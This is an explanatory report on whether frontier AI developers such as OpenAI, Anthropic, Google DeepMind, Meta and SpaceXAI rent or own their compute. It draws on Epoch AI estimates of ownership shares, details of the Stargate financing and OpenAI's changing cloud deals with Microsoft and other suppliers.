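# Renting versus owning AI compute: how frontier developers' supply has changed since 2023

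## What does it mean to own AI compute rather than rent it?

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. The most advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of accelerators, along with the networks, cooling and electricity to run them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, can own this capacity, directly or through a parent company, or rent it from a cloud company. Large sites cost so much up front that developers often rent, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

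In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly used their own. Since then, the renters have signed leases directly with landlords, commissioned chips and begun planning sites, and some of the owners have started renting out capacity. It is not clear whether this amounts to a shift toward ownership, partly because "owning compute" can mean several different things.

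### Six layers of ownership

An AI data center has six layers, each of which can be held by a different company: the chip design, legal title to the chips, the building and its land, the power contract, the daily operation of the machines, and the choice of workloads. A company that holds several successive layers is vertically integrated. The layers of the campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses for some of its largest workloads, are divided among about as many companies as possible.

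Nvidia designs the accelerators at Abilene. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe constructs the buildings, according to Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). A $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, funds of the asset manager Blue Owl, and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure pays for the buildings (Crusoe, 2025). JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), and the plans include 300 megawatts of on-site generation. Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a press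 report quoted by Siegler.

So OpenAI holds one of the six layers, the choice of workloads. That layer matters most to a developer day to day, but the others also carry powers and risks. Whoever has title to the chips can pledge them for a loan, and bears the loss when newer chips make them obsolete. Commitments at different layers can also last for different lengths of time. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company's filing includes power contracts of up to 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A developer can therefore remain committed to a site long after the machines in it are gone.

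Operating a data center involves two jobs that different companies may do. One company may keep the building powered and cool while another runs the machines. The company running the machines opens accounts, logs usage, replaces failed parts and can cut a customer off. Epoch AI makes this distinction at Abilene, where it treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility, although Oracle provides the cloud service to OpenAI. Here, "operator" means the company that runs the machines.

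### The companies involved

Five frontier developers matter most here: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta (whose frontier lab is Meta Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use for the same five. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies and own very little of the hardware they use. The other three labs belong to larger companies that own a great deal of hardware, but a lab cannot use all of its parent's hardware. Google, for instance, divides its chips among DeepMind, products such as search and advertising, and outside cloud customers.

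Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in many counts, Oracle. Together they own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Newer cloud companies, often called neoclouds, focus on renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest of these, with 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity by Epoch AI's count. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

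Cloud providers rely on landlords and lenders. A landlord secures a site and its power, builds the data halls and rents them out, as Crusoe does at Abilene. Lenders and investors supply the money and receive rent or interest in return. Investors can also be landlords. Macquarie (2026) announced a venture, Theseus Infrastructure, in which its funds and the Singaporean investor GIC will own data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

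A company can fit more than one of these labels. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. Meta owns compute on a very large scale but has also signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave.

### Five arrangements, from most rented to most owned

In a shared cloud, the developer reserves capacity on machines that a cloud company also rents to other customers. It buys components such as GPU time, networking bandwidth and storage, but no real estate, as Axios explains in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. The developer has the least control where the cloud company itself serves the developer's models to customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do. Epoch AI warns in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the developer may be unable to move this capacity to research.

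A dedicated cluster gives one developer all or nearly all of a site, but the cloud company still runs it. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or predominant user. In terms of the six layers, Anthropic's position is much the same as in a shared cloud, except that it has more capacity and shares the site with fewer customers, if any.

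Under a direct lease, the developer rents a building and its power from a landlord and runs accelerators there itself. In the simplest form, the landlord owns the building and the developer owns the chips. Companies that rent out space for other firms' hardware are called colocation providers. Anthropic has moved toward direct arrangements. Its $50 billion plan of November 2025, with the British company Fluidstack, was the first major build-out it took on directly instead of through cloud partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Anthropic has also discussed leasing directly from a data center developer majority-owned by Apollo Global Management, as The Information reported in *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

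A developer that lacks the cash to buy chips, or prefers not to, may use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows money, buys assets such as chips or buildings, and leases them to a user. If the vehicle holds the chips, outside investors have title to them while the developer runs them as if it owned them. This makes ownership hard to count. Epoch AI assigns compute to the company that controls it, without strict legal or financial criteria, so its totals for xAI and Meta can include hardware that outside investors partly own.

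At a fully owned site, the developer or its parent holds the chips, the building and the power contract, and operates the machines. Google comes closest to holding all six layers, since it also designs its TPUs. A developer can own a site without designing its own chips, and its reasons for owning may have little to do with cost. For example, xAI was already renting about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs from Oracle when they discussed a $10 billion cloud deal. Data Center Dynamics reported that the talks failed over Elon Musk's timetable and Oracle's doubts about the power supply at xAI's preferred location. xAI chose to build its own supercomputer in Memphis instead.

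The table sets the typical holder of each layer side by side.

| Arrangement | Chip design | Title to chips | Building and land | Power contract | Daily operation | Choice of workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Chip vendor or cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Developer, within the capacity it rents |
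| Dedicated cluster | Chip vendor or cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Developer |
| Direct lease | Chip vendor or developer | Developer | Landlord | Landlord or developer | Developer | Developer |
| Chips leased from a special-purpose vehicle | Chip vendor or developer | Vehicle | Developer, landlord or vehicle | Developer or landlord | Developer | Developer |
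| Fully owned site | Chip vendor or developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The developer operates the machines in every arrangement in the table from the direct lease onward, but it does not always have title to them. It has title under a direct lease and again at a site it fully owns. In between, when a vehicle holds the chips, outside investors have title, so a developer can run every machine in a building without owning any of them. The table's ordering from less to more owned is therefore rough.

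Actual deals don't fit neatly into the table's rows. Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, worth about $35 billion, involves a Texas site that Hut 8, a bitcoin miner, is building and will operate. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda buys chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its investors, and sells the computing capacity to Anthropic, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*. Although several companies are involved, Anthropic is a cloud customer.

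### Where each developer stood in 2023

OpenAI announced in January 2023 that Microsoft's Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all its workloads (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic rented from two rivals, Google and Amazon. Google was its "preferred" cloud provider from early 2023 (Meyer, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*, 2023), and Amazon was its "primary" one from September (Anthropic, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*). Google trained its largest model, Gemini Ultra, on its own TPUs in several of its data centers (Gemini Team, *Gemini*, 2023). Meta pretrained Llama 2 on its own clusters but also used outside cloud compute for fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation (Meta AI, *Llama 2*, 2023). xAI got the first version of its Grok model running on GPUs from Oracle, whose technology chief recalled that xAI wanted many more than it received (The Stack,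 *Larry Ellison*).

### Why the difference matters for regulation

A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much capacity they use, if only for billing, and it can refuse them service. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) built on this, proposing that the US government make providers identify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues went further in 2024 and suggested that providers could also verify what customers do and deny compute to developers without a licence. In operator-based enforcement, the general form of this idea, cloud providers and data-center operators check AI training, record it and, if the law requires, stop it. An owner-operator, a developer that both owns and runs the data center where it trains its models, has no outside compute provider to check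 it. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to cover in-house compute, but the developer would then be checking itself.

### Two units: H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs differ in speed, so comparing developers' compute requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) counts any accelerator by its peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI divides the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. (For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed.) Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is worth roughly two-thirds of an H100e, so the 700,000 chips at the Indiana campus count as about 470,000 H100e. Because the unit measures only peak speed, it does not account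 for slower networking or idle time.

A fleet's size can be measured in gigawatts of electricity it can draw, and companies disclose power more readily than chip counts. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and in Epoch AI's model it is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. Confusing the two can produce large errors. For example, Abilene's developers describe it as a 1.2-gigawatt campus, while Epoch AI puts its IT power at 824 megawatts.

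OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It assumes that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold in the preceding years, after a short delay for installation, and divides the power among the chip types according to how much each draws in a server. Epoch AI also has to guess what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts, and gives a 90% chance that the figure refers to IT power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

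Gigawatts don't convert to H100e at a fixed rate, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 uses about 1,450 watts of IT power, so 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so an all-GB200 fleet would reach about 2.3 million H100e on the same power. OpenAI's mixed fleet fell between the two. Abilene, with its newer chips, reaches about 1.02 million H100e on less than half the power of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

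## How much frontier compute belongs to the developers that use it?

At the end of 2025, about half of the compute that the five frontier developers used belonged to the developer using it or to its parent company. A year earlier the share was probably a little higher, at around 57%. Epoch AI doesn't publish either number, but both can be calculated from two datasets it released in 2026, one estimating who owns the world's AI chips and the other estimating who uses them.

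Both datasets contain modeled estimates, because companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they have. Epoch AI works from evidence such as chip makers' revenue, electricity use and cloud bills, and gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values. It then runs the model many times, drawing values at random from those ranges. Its central estimate is the median result, and its uncertainty interval covers the middle 90% of results.

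### Who owns the chips

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Epoch AI bases figures like this on the revenue reported by chip vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs). Dividing that revenue by estimated prices gives an approximate number of chips.

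Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. It credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon through 2025 because, as far as it can tell, outside buyers had received few or none by then. Nvidia's chips are harder to trace because the company has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies. For 2024, analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

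Epoch AI then checked Microsoft's and Meta's shares against their total capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have shrunk as a proportion of Meta's spending during an AI build-out. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

Revenue shares also need a small correction for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get about 3% to 6% more chips.

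Epoch AI can base its estimates for two companies on data centers instead. CoreWeave has published its GPU count and power capacity, and almost all of xAI's chips are at two large sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

### Who uses them

The users dataset, released in September 2026, estimates each developer's compute separately, whoever owns the chips.

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its compute over several years, and it did so in units of power. Epoch AI reports the figures as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and converts them to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Power grew almost tenfold in those two years, and compute grew about seventeenfold because newer chips deliver more compute per watt. The 2023 figure is uncertain because OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt,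 so 0.2 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

OpenAI's cloud spending supports the power-based estimate for 2025, but for the end of 2024 it implies 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power-based estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power-based figure because it needs fewer assumptions about how spending rose within each year.

Anthropic has made no such disclosure. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to play down a rival, so Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, which provide about 977. The result is 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests a bigger gap between the two companies.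 It spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference.

Epoch AI's only basis for estimating Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 is the company's reported spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A growth curve fitted to those totals gives an annual spending rate of about $3.58 billion at the turn of the year. At an estimated $1.95 per H100e-hour, and with 8,760 hours in a year, that rate implies Anthropic was renting about 209,000 H100e.

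SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because SpaceX has described the Colossus sites in its financial filings. Those sites held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented capacity and smaller sites.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs start with the chips their parent companies own and subtract from that total. Some of those chips weren't running yet, because vendors record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. Because Google was buying chips so quickly, this delay implies that only about 69% of its chips, or 3.4 million H100e, were in operation at the end of 2025.

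Epoch AI then has to guess how much of that went to DeepMind. Alphabet's finance chief said Google Cloud received around half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025. The Cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and Epoch AI attributes about 35% of it to DeepMind, along with about 57% of the other half. Averaging the two gives DeepMind an overall share of 46%, or 1.58 million H100e.

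The 57% is probably the weakest number in the calculation. In its favor, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research, not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. But Google's search, advertising and other products also need a great deal of AI compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of the total could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

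It is also unclear how much of Meta's compute goes to its frontier lab. Much of it runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see, and in early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. But it later spent heavily on hiring for the lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute." Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at about 52%, with a range from 33% to 81%. It adds about 91,000 H100e for cloud capacity that Meta may have started renting by the end of the year.

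The table gives the estimates in millions of H100e. The last column removes the rented parts of Meta's and SpaceXAI's compute.

| Developer | End of 2024 (90% interval) | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth in 2025 | Owned by developer or parent, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5× | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8× | 1.58 |
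| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7× | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0× | 0.91 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0× | 0.55 |

Epoch AI's methodology page has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 0.64 million, but the difference is too small to affect the shares below.

### The user-owned share

The user-owned share is the compute in the last column divided by the total for all five developers. In thousands of H100e, the calculation for the end of 2025 is:

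(1,583 + 996 + 615 − 91 − 61) ÷ 6,127 = 3,042 ÷ 6,127 ≈ 50%

For the end of 2024, Epoch AI's model includes no rented compute for Meta and 34,000 H100e of rented capacity and smaller sites for SpaceXAI:

(420 + 248 + 203 − 34) ÷ 1,466 = 837 ÷ 1,466 ≈ 57%

The share of frontier compute owned by the developers that use it fell by about seven percentage points, because rented compute grew about 4.9-fold during 2025 while compute that developers owned and used grew about 3.6-fold. Anthropic's compute grew fastest, and Anthropic owned almost none of it.

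The owned share was probably above half at the end of 2023, but any exact percentage would be a guess because Epoch AI's methodology covers that date only for OpenAI. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and finish the year with the equivalent of 600,000. That implies it started the year with the equivalent of about 260,000. If its AI lab had the 45% share that Epoch AI assumes for 2024, the lab had roughly 117,000 H100e, slightly more than OpenAI. DeepMind very likely had more compute than Anthropic, which would put the owners ahead overall.

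These shares are also approximate because the median of a total differs from the total of the medians when the possible values are skewed, as they are for DeepMind and Meta. This effect is small compared with the intervals. The user-owned share at the end of 2025 would be 68% if all three owners were at the top of their intervals and both renters at the bottom, and 33% if the errors were reversed. It is unlikely that all five estimates are that wrong and all shift the share in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 40% to 60% for 2025 and 45% to 70% for 2024.

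Those ranges overlap so much that the fall could be an artifact. OpenAI's spending-based estimates would put the share at about 53% in 2024 and just over 50% in 2025, hardly a change. Meta's 2024 figure is also doubtful. SemiAnalysis attributed only a small part of Meta's 2024 compute to the company's frontier lab, although it isn't clear what SemiAnalysis was counting, since the lab didn't yet exist under that name. Using the bottom of Epoch AI's 2024 interval for Meta would also put that year's share at about 53%. Making both changes would turn the fall into a rise of one or two percentage points.

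A modest fall is still more likely than a rise. The estimated share of compute owned by the developers that use it fell in 2025, even though Epoch AI already assumes that DeepMind and Meta's lab each received a larger part of their parents' compute than in 2024. At the least, these estimates give no evidence that frontier developers as a group moved toward owning their compute in 2025.

### Why the hyperscalers' share tells a different story

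Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share measures how concentrated ownership is, regardless of who uses the chips, so the increase doesn't show that AI companies are buying up their own supply.

Three of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) have no in-house lab among the frontier developers in the users dataset, so their purchases add to the hyperscalers' 71% share without raising the user-owned share. When Oracle buys accelerators for the Abilene campus, for example, OpenAI still rents the compute it uses there. SpaceX's purchases for its own lab increase how much of its compute a developer owns, but they lower the hyperscalers' share because SpaceX isn't one of the five.

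The two measures also cover very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. The 3 million H100e that the five frontier developers both owned and used was about a fifth of the running total, and all the compute they used was probably less than half of it. Much of the rest served other cloud customers, smaller AI companies, and products such as recommender systems.

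Epoch AI's estimates of the hyperscalers' share differ between editions. A newsletter post put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other," which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Removing the double count raises a two-thirds share to about 70%. Later that month, Epoch AI added chips smuggled into China, which raises the total and slightly lowers the hyperscalers' share. Comparisons over time therefore have to use a single edition, and both editions show a rise of roughly seven or eight percentage points.

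### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it. This compute made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it at that size would lower the user-owned share at the end of 2025 from 50% to about 46%.

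The 50% share covers five American developers and no Chinese ones, so it may not hold for frontier AI worldwide. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the users dataset covers only the largest American developers so far, and the ownership dataset puts Chinese customers into a single group. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China.

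Epoch AI credits chips to the company that controls them, so some of the "owned" compute belongs partly to outside investors. The datasets also don't record who owns the buildings. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that hyperscalers own the data centers that contain almost 60% of their capacity and lease the rest. Some of Google's and Meta's own compute may therefore be in leased buildings.

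The largest gap in the data is 2026. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX also began renting capacity to Anthropic and others in 2026, which lowers the user-owned share. Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom by early 2026, and these would raise the share if Anthropic keeps ownership of them. But Anthropic was also renting much more. It reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

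## How far has OpenAI moved away from Microsoft's cloud?

Microsoft no longer has the exclusive rights it held in 2023 to supply OpenAI's compute and to sell access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has used this freedom mostly to rent compute from other companies. By mid-2026 it had also bought land for its own campus in Georgia, but construction will not begin until 2027.

### Exclusive training and exclusive sales

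In 2023, Azure was the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research and products, including its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Exclusivity over research determined where OpenAI could train its models, and the API terms controlled which clouds could sell them. OpenAI and Microsoft ended the two arrangements at different times.

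OpenAI's move away from Microsoft's cloud began with training. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant that OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work before turning to anyone else (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. In the same deal, OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. The API stayed exclusive to Azure under a contract running until 2030.

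OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal after nine months, as part of a wider deal. Under the deal, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The deal left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion.

The size of OpenAI's plans helps explain why Microsoft agreed. OpenAI was then talking about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, a figure it later scaled back. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argued that OpenAI's ambitions far exceeded what Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet. If so, Microsoft gave up a right it could not have fully used and got a very large order.

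The October deal changed the rules on sales much less. OpenAI could offer its non-API products to anyone, and its API to US national security customers, on any cloud. Otherwise, the API would remain exclusive to Azure until OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AI that rivals people across a wide range of tasks) and an independent panel agreed.

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft announced an amendment to its agreement with OpenAI that lets OpenAI serve all of its products from any cloud. Azure is still the "primary" cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap.

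Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, says the amendment mostly made official what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI had agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 it made Amazon the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

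The April amendment changed very little for training, because OpenAI had been free to choose its suppliers since October and was already training major models outside Azure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its most capable model at the time, on Oracle's cloud at the Abilene campus, according to the company's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published two days after the amendment.

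### Stargate and the problem of borrowing

OpenAI initially planned to build AI infrastructure. In January 2025, the month Microsoft loosened its terms, OpenAI announced the Stargate initiative at the White House. Chief executive Sam Altman originally envisioned a joint venture with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank that would invest as much as $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The goal was to secure 10 gigawatts by 2029.

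The plan ran into trouble over financing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays an account by The Information based on unnamed sources. OpenAI employees searched the country for sites that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, favoring places where power would be available in 2026 and 2027. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. But they found that OpenAI would pay a significant premium to borrow on its own, and that lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

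Lenders care who the tenant is because they rely on the rent to repay the loan. Few could be confident that a young company with large losses would still be paying rent at the end of a 15-year lease like Oracle's at Abilene. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* cites a projection that OpenAI would burn through as much as $115 billion by 2029.

Oracle therefore became the tenant, and OpenAI became Oracle's customer. In July 2025 the two companies announced another 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity, which SoftBank did not help finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Oracle ink deal to build massive Stargate data center*. Oracle and OpenAI reportedly agreed to share any cost overruns and savings, so OpenAI bears some of the construction risk for buildings it won't own.

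By September, Stargate's planned capacity had reached nearly 7 gigawatts, with more than $400 billion of investment expected over three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Most of the new capacity was to come from Oracle. Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites* values Oracle's part at more than $300 billion over five years. SB Energy, a SoftBank energy and data center developer, was to provide another 1.5 gigawatts in Texas and Ohio.

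OpenAI still hoped to build one of the Texas sites itself, a 1-gigawatt campus in Milam County, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, and the companies announced a compromise in January 2026. Each put $500 million into SB Energy, which would build, own and operate the campus, while OpenAI would control the design. According to The Information, the design covers the cooling, power systems, racks, and the way accelerators connect to form a cluster.

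Control of the design is valuable because the design affects which chips a building can hold and how large a training run it can support. But OpenAI can't sell the Milam County campus or borrow against it, and designing a cluster doesn't give it ownership of the chips inside. OpenAI's $500 million bought a stake in SB Energy, its landlord. If SB Energy profits from the rent OpenAI pays, OpenAI will get a small part of that profit back.

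### Who supplies OpenAI now

OpenAI also expanded a $38 billion cloud agreement with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. The expanded deal includes 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Cerebras, a smaller rival of Nvidia, agreed to supply 750 megawatts for running models that need to respond quickly. The 42neurons newsletter's *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations* lists $22.4 billion of contracts with CoreWeave in 2025, though this is weaker evidence than a company statement.

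In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another lease from SB Energy, for about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, the largest single site.

| Supplier | Date of main deal | Size | Who operates the machines | Running or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025, adding to earlier deals | $250 billion of additional services | Microsoft | Running, but the new spending has no published timeline |
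| Oracle | July 2025, adding to Abilene | About 6 GW in total; over $300 billion | Oracle | Part of Abilene running; most of the rest under development in July 2026 |
| CoreWeave | 2025 | $22.4 billion | CoreWeave | Amount running unclear |
| Google | Summer 2025 | Unclear | Google | Amount running unclear |
| Amazon | February 2026, expanding an earlier deal | $138 billion, including 2 GW of Trainium | Amazon | Some running by July 2026; amount unclear |
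| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW through 2028; $10 billion | Unclear | Some running by early 2026 |
| SB Energy, Milam County | January 2026 | 1 GW | Unclear; SB Energy operates the building | Announced |
| SB Energy, Ohio | August 2026 | About 8 GW | Unclear; SB Energy operates the building | Announced; first 800 MW due in 2028 |

OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for nearly all its computing. Microsoft is still a very large supplier, with a little over a third of OpenAI's priced commitments. The five priced cloud and computing contracts in the table total about $720 billion, and Azure's $250 billion is 35% of that. This share is a rough guide, because the contracts cover different periods and the total leaves out Google and OpenAI's older commitments to Azure. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Using that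 figure instead of $250 billion raises Azure's share to 37%.

OpenAI has announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators, developed with Broadcom. Adding these deals to the total would count some gigawatts twice, because OpenAI's contracts with cloud companies and landlords already include some of the buildings and electricity the chips need. The deals also don't show that OpenAI owns chips. At the end of 2025, it still bought Nvidia hardware through partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware.

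### What is actually running

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had already passed its 10-gigawatt goal for 2029. That total counts capacity it had secured, not data centers in operation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had added three of the gigawatts in the previous 90 days, two of them from Amazon. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025.

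Abilene shows how long it can take to turn a contract into working compute. Its first two buildings opened in September 2025, a year after Crusoe began construction. The next two were due in March 2026 but were still not running in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which draws on building permits and satellite images. Cleanview's comparison with Amazon's Indiana campus implies that Abilene had about 200 megawatts in March. That fits two finished buildings out of eight, if Epoch AI's figure of 824 megawatts covers the whole campus. The site also went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

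Some of OpenAI's plans have shrunk or run into obstacles. It canceled an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Crusoe leased the capacity to Microsoft instead. OpenAI also paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. In New Mexico, the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate campus.

Building private power plants to avoid waiting for the grid has also been expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, while Cleanview puts the typical cost of an empty building with a power connection at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The contracts that determine how much of the difference OpenAI pays aren't public.

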